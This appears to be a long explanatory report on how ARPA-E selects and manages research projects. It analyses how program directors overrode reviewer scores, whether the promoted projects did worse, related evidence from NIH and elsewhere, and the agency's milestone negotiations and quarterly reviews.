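| Criterion | Weight | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 30% | An idea that could transform its field, with a plausible route to market |
| Technical merit | 30% | A new but feasible approach, clear deliverables and a plan for the main risks |
| Qualifications | 30% | Experience with work of similar risk and complexity, and access to equipment |
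| Management plan | 10% | A sensible schedule, budget and division of labor |

The reviewer's overall score is a weighted average of the four marks. A bold idea from an inexperienced team might get 5 for impact, 4 for merit, and 3 for both qualifications and management, for an overall score of 3.9. A more ordinary idea from an excellent team might get 3 for impact, 4 for merit, and 5 for the other two, for an overall score of 4.1. The ordinary idea scores higher because 40 percent of the weight is on the team and its plan.

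ARPA-E considers the reviewers' written comments the most valuable part of their work. It usually limits applicants' replies to four pages or fewer. A later call, *Exploratory Topics*, still included a deadline for these replies. Before making its recommendations, the merit review board meets the reviewers in person to discuss some of the applications. The board also considers what the agency calls "program policy considerations".

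The agency's director can reject the board's recommendations but rarely does. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the vast majority of decisions follow what the program director proposed. If a program director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a colleague runs its review and manages the project if ARPA-E funds it.

### Counting the promoted projects

ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers but doesn't have to follow them, so researchers can compare the proposals it chose with those it would have chosen by score alone. They can't do this for DARPA, which has no outside scores.

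Goldstein and Kearney made the comparison for focused programs, excluding OPEN calls and a few programs that scored applications differently. Their sample was 1,216 full proposals to 33 programs. The proposals averaged three reviews each, and ARPA-E selected 31 percent of them.

BEEST, an early ARPA-E program for electric-vehicle batteries, illustrates their method. The program received 74 full proposals, of which ARPA-E selected nine, though it eventually funded ten teams. Goldstein and Kearney ranked the 74 proposals by average score and drew a line under the ninth. They called a proposal "promoted" if ARPA-E selected it from below the line. Each promoted proposal took the place of one above the line, which they called "demoted".

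Averages are not the only way to rank proposals. An agency that wanted to avoid controversy could rank them by their lowest score, which favors proposals that nobody disliked. One that wanted bold ideas could rank them by their highest score, which favors proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer. Goldstein and Kearney tried all three rankings on the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which together received $393 million from ARPA-E:

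| Position in the rankings | Share of the 165 projects |
|---|---|
| Below the line by average score | 55% |
| Below the line by lowest score | 52% |
| Below the line by highest score | 47% |
| Below the line in all three rankings | 28% |
| Above the line in all three rankings | 27% |

The 28 percent, or about 46 projects, are the clearest examples of discretion, because none of the three rankings would have funded them.

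If ARPA-E had chosen proposals at random, about 69 percent of its choices would have come from below the line, since it rejected 69 percent of proposals. If it had strictly followed the scores, none would have. The actual share was 55 percent, so by this measure ARPA-E's choices looked more like random selection than a strict ranking.

However, reviewers didn't necessarily dislike a proposal that fell below the line. The tenth-ranked proposal in BEEST would have counted as promoted even if it had missed the line by a hundredth of a point. The scores are also so imprecise that a different group of three reviewers could easily have moved many proposals across the line. Scores for the same proposal typically had a standard deviation of about 0.74 points, so the average of three reviews has a standard error of roughly 0.4. According to the National Academies, the applications that ARPA-E selected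 had an average score of 3.7, only 0.4 points higher than the average for those it didn't select (3.3).

The National Academies' 2017 review used the same agency records and found that a slightly lower share of projects, 49 percent, were "discretionarily selected", its term for promoted. The review went down each program's ranking by average score until the money ran out, whereas Goldstein and Kearney counted down to the number of projects ARPA-E had selected.

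This difference in method probably doesn't explain the gap. When Goldstein and Kearney tried drawing the line by budget, it fell higher up the ranking in nearly every program, so more projects counted as promoted. One likely reason is that applicants ask for more than they get. The average request was $2.8 million, but completed projects started with an average of $2.1 million, so a program could fund more projects than the requests implied. Goldstein and Kearney chose the other method, which gave a more cautious estimate. Their figure may be higher because they counted only completed projects with scores in the standard format.

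The share of promoted projects also varied widely between programs, from about 30 percent to 91 percent. Some program directors may use their discretion more than others, as the National Academies suggested, but the range alone is weak evidence for this because programs also differed in how selective they were. ARPA-E selected as few as 10 percent of full applications in some programs and as many as 70 percent in others. If every program director had drawn lots, the share of promoted projects would have ranged from around 30 percent in the least selective programs to around 90 percent in the most selective, almost exactly the range that the National Academies found.

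All these figures describe ARPA-E's first years. The National Academies gave no newer ones when they announced their second review in 2026.

### How scores affected the odds

A high score still improved an applicant's chances. Goldstein and Kearney compared proposals within the same program and found that each extra point of average score raised the chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 if ARPA-E had strictly followed the ranking. An extra point in a proposal's highest score raised the chance by 17 percentage points, and an extra point in its lowest score raised it by 8.

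Average reviewer scores explained little of the variation in which proposals ARPA-E selected. A model that included both average scores and differences between programs explained only 13 percent of that variation. Roughly half of that 13 percent seems to come from the differences between programs, some of which funded a larger share of their applicants.

The four criteria also mattered unequally. High marks for impact and merit predicted selection, while marks for qualifications and management had little or no connection with it. In the earlier example, the bold idea from the inexperienced team scored 3.9 and the ordinary idea from the excellent team scored 4.1. A program director who looked only at impact and merit would have chosen the bold idea, which would then have counted as promoted. But this can't account for most of the promoted projects, because the results barely changed when Goldstein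 and Kearney repeated their analysis using only the marks for impact, then only those for merit.

They also tested whether disagreement among reviewers helped a proposal. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, which is zero when all the reviewers give the same score and rises as the scores spread out. Among proposals in the same program with the same average score, a proposal with a standard deviation one point higher was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected.

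For example, a proposal with overall scores of 5, 4 and 2 would have an average of 3.67 and a sample standard deviation of about 1.53. A proposal that got 3.67 from all three reviewers would have the same average but a standard deviation of zero. The model's coefficient on standard deviation is 0.137, so it predicts that the first proposal's chance of selection is 0.137 × 1.53 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points, higher. The second proposal would need an average of about 4.5 to have the same predicted chance.

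Few proposals divided their reviewers that much. At the typical standard deviation of 0.74, the predicted advantage over a unanimous panel is about 10 points. The margin of error is also wide, running from almost zero to about twice the estimated effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney dropped the proposals with fewer than three reviews. Two reviews are a poor measure of disagreement, so dropping those proposals should have made a real effect clearer, although the smaller sample would have made it harder to detect.

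There is better evidence that program directors wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer. Goldstein and Kearney fitted a model that included each proposal's highest and lowest scores. An extra point on the highest score added 16 percentage points to the chance of selection, while an extra point on the lowest added less than 3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this estimate, a proposal scored 5, 4 and 2 had about the same chance of selection as one scored 5, 4 and 4.

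Some of this apparent preference for enthusiasm is agreement with the majority, because proposals with a high top score tend to have a high median score too. After Goldstein and Kearney added the median score to the model, an extra point on the highest score was associated with only about a 6 percentage point higher chance of selection, compared with 16 for an extra point on the median. The effect of the highest score was barely significant in the full sample, but it became larger and more significant when they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews. Program directors seem to have mostly agreed with most reviewers, given some extra credit for an enthusiastic review and given little weight to the most critical one. By these estimates, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 is more likely to be selected at ARPA-E than one with three 4s.

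The economists Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that other expert scientists also value disagreement among a proposal's reviewers, and that those who know the proposal's subject best value it most. ARPA-E's program directors are experts in the subjects of their own programs, so their choices fit this pattern. The scientists' preference for disagreement weakens when money is tight but doesn't disappear. Carson and colleagues estimated that taking these preferences into account in a process like that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, would change marginal funding decisions for 10 percent of projects.

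### What reviewers wrote

Several program directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments instead. To test this, Goldstein and Kearney searched 3,561 reviews for 15 adjectives related to novelty and risk, such as "innovative", "unproven" and "ambitious". They excluded phrases like "not novel" and checked whether each word predicted selection.

Proposals were more likely to be selected if reviewers called them "innovative" and less likely if reviewers called them "difficult" or "impossible". But once Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the average review score, "creative" was the only word that significantly predicted selection. If every reviewer of a proposal used it, the chance of selection was 38 percentage points higher than if none did. For a proposal with three reviews, each reviewer who used the word therefore corresponded to an increase of about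 13 points.

This result could be a coincidence. Only about 70 reviews (2 percent) contained the word, and with 15 words tested, there was perhaps a one-in-eight chance that at least one would show such a strong effect by luck. Counting words is also a crude way to measure what reviewers thought. Reviews containing "original" had lower scores than the rest, but the reviewers may have been referring to an original plan or estimate, not praising the idea's originality.

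The word counts also give some reason to doubt that ARPA-E's reviewers were afraid of risk. Reviews with the words "risky" or "ambitious" had higher scores than reviews without them, perhaps partly because ARPA-E asks reviewers to reward ideas that could transform a field. Choosing projects by these reviewers' scores might therefore produce a more adventurous set than peer review does elsewhere. If so, the share of promoted projects is a poor guide to how many risky ideas an ordinary funding agency would have rejected.

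### The case for overriding the scores

ARPA-E's staff gave several reasons for departing from the ranking. One was that they wanted each program to include a variety of approaches, as BEEST did. Program directors may therefore compare a proposal only with others of its type, and fund the best of each. According to the National Academies, they told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, in 2012 that funding technologies with different levels of risk increased "the likelihood that at least one of them would work".

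Choosing lower-scored proposals can make a program more likely to produce at least one success. Suppose a program can fund three projects, and the three highest-scoring proposals all depend on the same battery chemistry, which has a 20 percent chance of working. If the projects succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is also 20 percent. If the program director instead picks three unrelated projects, each with only a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one works rises to 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent.

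Reviewers are badly placed to make this judgement because they see only a small share of the proposals. The median reviewer in Goldstein and Kearney's data wrote six reviews, while the BEEST program had 74 proposals. A reviewer who gave high marks to three similar proposals might well have agreed that ARPA-E shouldn't fund all of them.

Program directors also said that they sometimes gave less weight to reviewers who were judging a proposal far from their own expertise, or who tended to give low scores. If a proposal has only three reviews and one reviewer marks everything a point too low, its average falls by a third of a point, which is most of the typical gap between selected and rejected applications. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't check whether program directors made these adjustments correctly, because most reviewers had judged too few proposals.

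The applicants' replies may matter too. A low score can come from a misunderstanding that the applicant can correct, which would help explain why a single low score did so little harm. But Goldstein and Kearney had no data on the replies, so they couldn't separate the effect of persuasive replies from that of a general tolerance for criticism.

Finally, a program director can change a proposal before funding it. Program directors told the Government Accountability Office that they sometimes negotiated the budget, scope, timetable and milestones during selection. If a reviewer scored a proposal low because its budget was too large or its schedule unrealistic, a program director could fix the problem instead of rejecting the proposal. Some promoted projects may therefore have been better than the versions that reviewers scored.

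Research on other organisations gives some support both to reviewers and to the people who overrule them. The National Academies cite a randomised study by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own field. The first finding is a reason to doubt low scores for new ideas, while the second is a reason for program directors to be cautious, since proposals to a focused program are often close to their field too.

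The National Academies also describe a study of NIH grants by Li and Agha, which found that funded proposals with a review score one standard deviation worse produced 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. A later analysis of the same grants by Fang and colleagues, which Goldstein and Kearney discuss, found that the scores could distinguish the very best proposals but couldn't predict how most of the others would perform. That would leave a program director plenty of room to choose among proposals with middling scores, but less reason to reject one with a top score.

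Hoffman and colleagues found that when managers overruled a hiring test and chose people with lower scores, those people left their jobs sooner. The managers presumably thought they knew something the test had missed. Program directors could be overconfident in the same way, although ARPA-E expects many projects to fail, whereas an employer usually wants most new hires to work out.

### Personal preference

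A less flattering explanation is that program directors funded what they liked. They often have similar careers to the outside reviewers, so a program director is in effect one more reviewer, whose opinion outweighs all the others combined. A director who has spent 20 years working on lithium batteries may see promise in a lithium proposal because they know the field well, or because the proposal resembles their own work.

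The interviews give some support to this explanation. Some program directors wanted a mixture of safe and risky projects in each program, while others preferred high risk throughout. An applicant's chances may therefore have depended partly on who ran the program. Goldstein and Kearney accept that such preferences could dominate the decisions, but they couldn't measure the preferences because that would require many more decisions by each program director across several programs.

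The patterns in the scores don't show whether program directors weighed the reviews carefully or relied on instinct. A program director who read every comment carefully would tend to agree with the majority of reviewers and discount a badly argued low score. So would one who relied on instinct, if that instinct came from the same training as the reviewers'. Goldstein and Kearney point out that program directors may have been responding to something that correlated with high scores or the word "creative", rather than to the reviews themselves.

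ARPA-E could ask two program directors to choose independently from the same proposals. If they mostly picked the same low-scoring projects, they would probably be seeing something that the scores had missed. If they picked different ones, personal taste would be a more likely explanation, though they could also disagree because they wanted different mixtures of projects. Agreement wouldn't prove that the choices were good, since the directors might share prejudices. ARPA-E would have to look at how the projects turned out.

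## Whether the lower-scored projects did worse

Among the 165 completed projects in their sample, Goldstein and Kearney compared the outcomes of the promoted projects, which a ranking by reviewer score would have rejected, with those of the rest. The two groups produced papers, patent applications and commercial interest at about the same rate. But the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference, and nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E turned down would have achieved.

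### How they measured results

Goldstein and Kearney found publications by searching Web of Science, a database of scientific papers, for each project's award number. They got the patent applications from ARPA-E, because teams must report their inventions to the Department of Energy. A project met their third measure, market engagement, if it had led to private investment, a further government partnership, a new company, a stock market listing, an acquisition or a commercial product. The teams reported these outcomes themselves and attributed them to ARPA-E's support.

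Goldstein and Kearney used a regression to compare projects in the same program that were led by the same type of organisation and had similar starting budgets. A simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading because, for example, university laboratories publish more than startups, and a $6 million project can produce more than a $200,000 one. The regression used starting rather than final budgets because program directors changed many budgets during the work, probably in response to how well it was going.

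Among projects in the same program, promoted ones were 6.7 percentage points more likely to produce a publication. After Goldstein and Kearney also adjusted for the type of organisation, promoted projects were 7.4 points less likely to produce one. Promoted projects had apparently gone more often to types of organisation that publish a lot. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

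The table gives the fully adjusted results for projects that fell below the line when ranked by average score. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Outcome | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
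| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −17 to +13 |

### Two exceptions among 15 comparisons

Goldstein and Kearney repeated the comparison using each project's lowest score, and then its highest, to determine which projects fell below the line, for a total of 15 comparisons. Thirteen showed no significant difference. The promoted projects did better than the others in eight of the 15 estimates and worse in seven.

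Both exceptions involved projects with a low minimum score, which means at least one reviewer had marked them down heavily. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 10.9 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three outputs. The second result is significant only under a looser test, and it partly repeats the first because a patent application is one of the three outputs.

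Luck could easily explain this. Even if promotion made no difference to any outcome, 15 independent comparisons would have a 54 percent chance of producing at least one result significant at the usual 5 percent level. (These comparisons overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different.) If the patent result is real, program directors may have been wrong to give the most critical reviewer so little weight when they chose projects, because 14 points is a third of the average rate. Or harsh reviewers may have disliked early-stage ideas, which take longer to patent.

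The patent rate didn't rise steadily with the scores. Any link between low scores and fewer patents should have been clearest among the projects that all three rankings would have rejected. These were 22 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application than projects that only one or two rankings would have rejected, but the standard error was 14 points. Projects that no ranking would have rejected were also less likely to produce one than that middle group, by about 9 points.

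Goldstein and Kearney also tried other measures, including the number of papers, highly cited papers, patents granted and private investment. In addition, they replaced the promoted label with the scores, which avoids treating two nearly identical proposals differently because they fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. They found no consistent pattern in any of these checks.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

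Promoted projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to publish, with a standard error of 7.6. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of about 20 points, which would reduce a project's chance of publishing from the average of 45 percent to 25 percent. They are also compatible with a modest improvement.

By a standard rule of thumb, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. Here, that is about 21 points for publications and 32 points for patent applications. Promotion could have reduced publications from these projects by a quarter, and Goldstein and Kearney would probably have missed it.

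In the abstract, they rule out only a "significant tradeoff" with short-term performance. Later they write that ARPA-E gained riskier and more creative ideas "without any tradeoff in short-term research outputs", a stronger claim than their data can support.

Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't compare a promoted project with the higher-scoring proposal it displaced, because ARPA-E never funded that proposal and so it had no results. They could only compare projects that the program director and the reviewers both liked with projects that the program director liked more than the reviewers did. A larger sample of funded projects wouldn't solve this problem.

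Similar results for those two groups could mean that program directors were good judges and had rejected the weaker of the high-scoring proposals. They could also mean that nobody could tell which projects would succeed, in which case ARPA-E might have done as well with a lottery. The rejected high scorers could even have been the best proposals. That seems unlikely, because program directors would have to have been worse than chance at choosing among the proposals reviewers liked, but the data don't exclude it.

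Program directors also managed the projects they had chosen. They could fix a weak proposal during negotiations, and they may have worked harder on projects they had defended against the reviewers' advice. If so, some promoted projects did well because of good management, and a funder that copied only the selection method might get worse results. Goldstein and Kearney suggest studying how selection and management interact. They also cite research, some of it by Goldstein, in which ARPA-E's projects did well on patents and publications compared with others funded by the Department of Energy. But ARPA-E differs from the rest of the department in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of project selection.

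### Too early and too few for breakthroughs

ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, and papers and patents are only early signs of progress towards that. A team can publish several good papers about a battery that will never be cheap enough to sell. The oldest projects in the sample had started only six years before Goldstein and Kearney stopped counting their outputs, and some had started as recently as mid-2014. The National Academies, whose 2017 review used the same records, warned that such a short series couldn't support conclusions "as robust as policy makers may want".

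Waiting longer would help, but 165 projects may never be enough to compare the rates of rare successes. Suppose that one in 100 ordinary projects transforms its industry, and that promoted projects are twice as likely to do so. The sample has about 91 promoted projects and 74 others. The promoted projects would have a 16 percent chance of producing no breakthroughs, and the others a 48 percent chance. Most likely there would be two or three breakthroughs in total, far too few to show that one group was better, even though discretion would have doubled the rate of the outcome ARPA-E cares about most.

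### The authors' ties to ARPA-E

Goldstein and Kearney disclose that their analysis began as consulting work for the National Academies' 2017 review of ARPA-E. Kearney is also an investor with The Engine Ventures, which backs some companies ARPA-E has funded, and therefore has some financial interest in the agency's reputation. A fellowship from Harvard's Belfer Center supported Goldstein, and the research had no dedicated grant. An earlier version of the analysis was Kearney's MIT thesis, supervised by Pierre Azoulay, their co-author on *Funding Breakthrough Research*.

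This means the National Academies' review and the later paper do not independently confirm each other. But it is not a specific reason to doubt the numbers, and Goldstein and Kearney report the results that look bad for ARPA-E along with the others.

### How well scores predict results elsewhere

If reviewers' scores are poor predictors in general, it is less surprising that ignoring them did no visible damage at ARPA-E. The largest body of evidence comes from NIH, where Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants and found that better-scored ones produced more citations and patents. Many of those grants had scores worse than the 40th percentile, which NIH would be unlikely to fund today.

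Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percent. Within that group, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant that later ranked in the top half for citations would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent in a lottery. Grants in the top 2 percent were noticeably more productive, but 17 percent of grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

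Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers should identify the top 20 percent of proposals, and that NIH should then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. Choosing by priorities is close to giving program directors discretion. But ARPA-E's program directors had more freedom than this, and sometimes chose proposals with very low scores. The NIH evidence supports picking the fifteenth-ranked proposal over the ninth more strongly than it supports picking the sixtieth.

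The 2009 economic stimulus that launched ARPA-E also gave one NIH institute enough money to fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the lower-scored grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as the others, with no statistically clear difference. As with the ARPA-E results, this doesn't prove that the two groups did equally well.

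### When people overrule the scores

Even if scores are weak predictors, the people who overrule them could predict worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could see the ratings but didn't have to follow them. For each standard deviation increase in how often a manager hired against the ratings, new hires stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The study found no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive.

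Unlike Goldstein and Kearney, Hoffman and colleagues also had data on some of the applicants managers had passed over, because firms sometimes hired them in a later month. Green applicants whom a manager had initially passed over for red ones stayed about 14 percent longer than those red applicants did.

This is strong evidence that confident experts can make things worse by overruling a score. But the hiring test was probably a better guide than ARPA-E's reviewers, because its makers built it by matching applicants' answers to how people later performed in the same job. ARPA-E's scores were the opinions of about three people, and nobody had calibrated them against results.

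Evidence from the NIH also favors the reviewers. Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied a prestigious NIH program for postdoctoral researchers and found that peer review predicted good science and a later independent research career better than program officers' discretion did, according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020). Picking promising young scientists is a different task from picking battery designs, but the result is a reason not to assume that agency staff know better.

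Discretion can also let in favoritism. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,488 applications to a 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan. Outside experts scored the proposals, then local panels chose the winners without having to explain their decisions. The scores explained little about who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organisation was to the people making the decisions. Men also won more often than women with similar scores, mainly because of decisions in natural resource management.

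At ARPA-E too, reviewers' scores explained little about which applicants won funding. That alone doesn't suggest favoritism, and ARPA-E has safeguards, such as giving a proposal to another program director when the first has a conflict of interest. But Goldstein and Kearney's analysis didn't cover applicants' connections to program directors, so it can't show how well the safeguards worked.

### Whether reviewers reject the best risky ideas

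The main argument for discretion is that peer review discards unusual ideas that deserve funding. Boudreau and colleagues' randomised study supports this, since evaluators marked down highly novel proposals. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined renewal outcomes for more than 100,000 NIH grants and measured risk in four ways, including whether the work had disrupted its field and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier research. By each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points.

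Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novel work did better than average. The results may differ because Azoulay and Greenblatt studied grants up for renewal, all of which had already impressed reviewers once. Among the grants NIH renewed, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that NIH was too cautious, though it may be right to be wary of some risky work. At least at NIH, a program director who could recognise good risky projects could therefore fund some that would otherwise be turned down.

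The main difficulty is recognising them. ARPA-E's program directors seemed to favor proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and some funders are formalizing this idea. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer in one of its programs guarantee funding for a single proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of similar "golden tickets".

Wang tested the reasoning behind these schemes on 10,625 papers that a major machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Many later appeared elsewhere, so Wang could see how often other researchers cited them, which gets around the problem of the missing rejects. Wang then supposed the conference had extra places equal to 10 percent of the papers it accepted. Filling them with the rejected papers that had the highest average scores would have beaten choosing papers with one unusually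 enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points in later citations, with an interval of about 4 to 11 points. Choosing papers with a lone enthusiast was about as good as a lottery.

This counts against a simple rule of backing whatever one reviewer loves. It counts less against ARPA-E's program directors, who read the comments, knew many of the reviewers and mostly agreed with the majority. Wang couldn't trace about 30 percent of the eligible papers, and average citations are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs. An earlier study by Xie and colleagues of the same conference, which Wang discusses, found that papers whose reviewers disagreed more were later cited more, even among rejected papers.

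*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) found that biomedical researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for one extra unit of variance in the reviewers' scores. The experiments did not test whether the projects researchers preferred turned out better.

### What a funder can infer

A funder can reasonably conclude that ARPA-E's program directors changed what the agency funded without any detected short-term harm. If the promoted projects had produced half as many papers and patents as the rest, Goldstein and Kearney would probably have seen some sign of it. The long-term benefit, which is the reason for giving program directors this power, is unproven. A funder that copies ARPA-E is betting that its own program directors will recognise good projects that reviewers miss, and it can't learn from ARPA-E's records whether they will.

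A funder could learn more by tracking the high-scoring proposals it rejects, since some of those applicants will find money elsewhere. Their later papers, patents and companies would give a rough idea of what the funder missed. A better but more expensive method would be to reserve a few awards in each program for high-scoring proposals that the program director had turned down, and choose among them by lottery. With three such awards in each of the 33 programs that Goldstein and Kearney studied, ARPA-E would have had 99 projects to compare with the promoted ones. Even then, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in how often projects published or applied for patents.

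## Setting milestones and revising them each quarter

After ARPA-E selects a proposal, it and the applicant must agree on the work, the budget and the milestones. Once the project begins, the program director reviews it every quarter and can change almost any part of it.

### Negotiating the award

The negotiation takes about 90 days. In a sample schedule, ARPA-E arranges a first discussion of budget and milestones by day 3 and settles the milestones with the team by day 30. The team revises its budget only after the two sides have drafted the milestones, so the budget depends on what the team has agreed to show. ARPA-E and the team also have to agree on patent rights, and ARPA-E reviews conflicts of interest and the project's environmental impact.

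In ARPA-E's internal records for 2009–2015, awards averaged $2.3 million and went as high as $9.1 million. Projects were initially planned to last from six months to four years. Most of the evidence on selection comes from the same records.

ARPA-E has reduced the usual cost share from 20 percent to 10 percent for small businesses, which also get a year before they have to start paying. A cost share is supposed to show that a team believes in its own project, but one former program director told the National Academies that it brought few benefits and might discourage companies from applying.

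The program director and the team set milestones by working backwards from the final result they hope for. According to the National Academies, each milestone should be specific, unambiguous and quantifiable. Go/no-go milestones usually begin early in the second year. Teams tend to propose milestones they are confident of reaching, while ARPA-E wants to push teams "to the edge, but not over".

Applicants have the opposite incentive before they win the money. Yet-Ming Chiang, a battery researcher at MIT whose company 24M won an ARPA-E award, told the National Academies that everyone pitching to DARPA knows to promise very aggressive milestones. Once DARPA decides to fund them, they negotiate hard for milestones they can meet. ARPA-E's applicants have the same reasons to do this. The program director can hold them to their original promises, but has reason to settle quickly because a good part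 of the director's three-year term has already passed.

Sometimes a single measurement is enough for a milestone. A Stanford team had a year to show that a panel could cool itself 5°C by radiating heat into space. Many people thought this was impossible in sunlight, so a thermometer reading would be strong evidence that the idea worked. The team succeeded, and ARPA-E paid for two more years.

A battery project needs more than one numerical target. The Department of Energy's *Phase II Go/No Go Milestones and Technical Metrics Template*, a form for its small business programs, covers what the team will measure, what value counts as success, and how someone will verify it. The table below uses a similar format for an imaginary three-year project to develop a car battery. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real award.

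| Month | What the team measures | Success value | Who checks | Go/no-go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Charge stored by a new electrode material | 20% more than the standard material, in three samples | Program director, from the team's data | No |
| 14 | Energy density and life of small cells | 300 watt-hours per kilogram, with 80% left after 100 cycles | Outside laboratory | Yes |
| 24 | Energy density and life of larger cells | 350 watt-hours per kilogram, with 80% left after 300 cycles | Outside laboratory | Yes |
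| 36 | Energy density and life of full-size cells | 400 watt-hours per kilogram, with 80% left after 1,000 cycles | Outside laboratory | Final result |

The last row shows why it helps to work backwards. If a full charge takes three hours and a full discharge another three, 1,000 cycles take 6,000 hours, or 250 days. To finish by month 36, the team needs its final cells by about month 27. A team that planned forwards might notice this deadline too late to meet it.

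ARPA-E's market advisers add milestones for tasks such as finding customers or investors. The National Academies warned that these could burden early-stage projects by making them look for investment before anyone knew whether the technology worked.

### The quarterly review

A standard clause in ARPA-E's awards lets the agency decide when, where and how often to hold review meetings, which the lead researcher must attend (Law Insider, *Review Meetings*). ARPA-E generally holds them every quarter, with other contact in between. In SWITCHES, a program on power electronics, each project had at least ten calls, visits or meetings a year with the program director's staff.

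ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024) explains the routine to teams in a program for putting power lines underground. Each quarter the team sends in a written report, which includes:

- a summary of up to a page
- a table of the milestones that are due or overdue
- about a page on the main risks to later milestones
- 10 to 15 pages of supporting data
- a short budget summary.

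ARPA-E asks teams to "show us that you met your milestones; don't just say that you did". Most of the review meeting that follows covers milestones that are due or overdue. The team and the program director then discuss later milestones and wider problems, including whether the project should change direction.

Program directors have help with this work. The GOPHURRS director works with a market adviser and four technical contractors, who track the projects and prepare feedback. Three more contractors handle contracts and invoices.

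After the meeting, ARPA-E sends the team written feedback with a status rating of green, yellow or red. The team has already assessed its own progress, but the agency doesn't always agree with it. In 2024 the ratings had these meanings:

| Rating | Whole project | Single milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Green | On track | Complete, and meets every requirement |
| Yellow | Behind schedule or in some difficulty, but looks recoverable | Incomplete but still likely to succeed, perhaps late or slightly below target, or there is doubt about whether the team has achieved it |
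| Red | Unlikely to meet its final targets or far behind schedule, with little prospect of recovery | Not achieved, with performance far below the target and the work well behind schedule |

A project's overall rating is partly a forecast. A yellow project and a red one may have missed the same milestone, and their ratings differ because of whether the program director expects the team to recover. Two program directors could reasonably disagree about that.

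The program director also tries to find out what the team has learned, which a record of met and missed targets would leave out. A team that misses a target but discovers why its material fails may be in a better position than one that meets the target without understanding how.

Teams had mixed feelings about the process. The founder of Foro Energy, which developed a laser drill, called the quarterly meeting "a big forcing function" and valued it highly. The lead researchers on projects at Harvard and at HRL Laboratories, an industrial research company, complained about the amount of paperwork.

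### After a miss or an easy success

Suppose the small cells in the imaginary battery project store enough energy at month 14 but lose a fifth of it after 60 cycles instead of 100. If the cause is a leaking seal, the program director could allow another three months. If the electrode material is breaking down, more time probably won't help, and the team may need a different material. The director could also lower or drop the target, for example if the team had found a buyer who wanted the battery for emergency backup and would rarely use it.

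The program director can also recommend changes to the team. HRL's project to build a new kind of transistor had two company partners with little experience, and both soon left. The National Academies gave ARPA-E credit for this but thought it should have chosen a stronger team initially. When a project is in serious trouble, the program director may speak to the team every week.

If a team misses a go/no-go milestone, ARPA-E can let the project continue, redirect it, put it on hold until there is more data, or suspend or terminate it. The agency will renegotiate milestones if it still sees a clear path to the final objective.

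The program director may also raise later targets or bring their deadlines forward when a team succeeds easily, because the original target may have been too low. This could discourage teams from doing much better than they promised. However, ARPA-E can also reward success with money. Azoulay and colleagues report that highly rated projects were likely to get bigger budgets.

Most public funders leave such decisions to the researchers, and some evidence supports this. Azoulay and colleagues discuss an earlier study of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them change direction freely. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants had predefined aims. This is a good argument against holding researchers to a fixed plan, but a weaker one against ARPA-E's approach, because the agency's plans can change, although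 a team that wants to change course has to persuade its program director first.

The case for giving program directors this power comes mostly from research on how companies manage their own projects. The ability to delay, expand, redirect or abandon a project is more valuable when the project is more uncertain. A program director who oversees many projects may also be more willing than a project's team to admit that the project needs to change.

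### How often ARPA-E changed its projects

At least 45 percent of the projects in the 2009–2015 records had a milestone added or deleted. For 28 percent of projects, this happened in fewer than one in four of the quarters measured, and for 17 percent it happened at least once a year on average.

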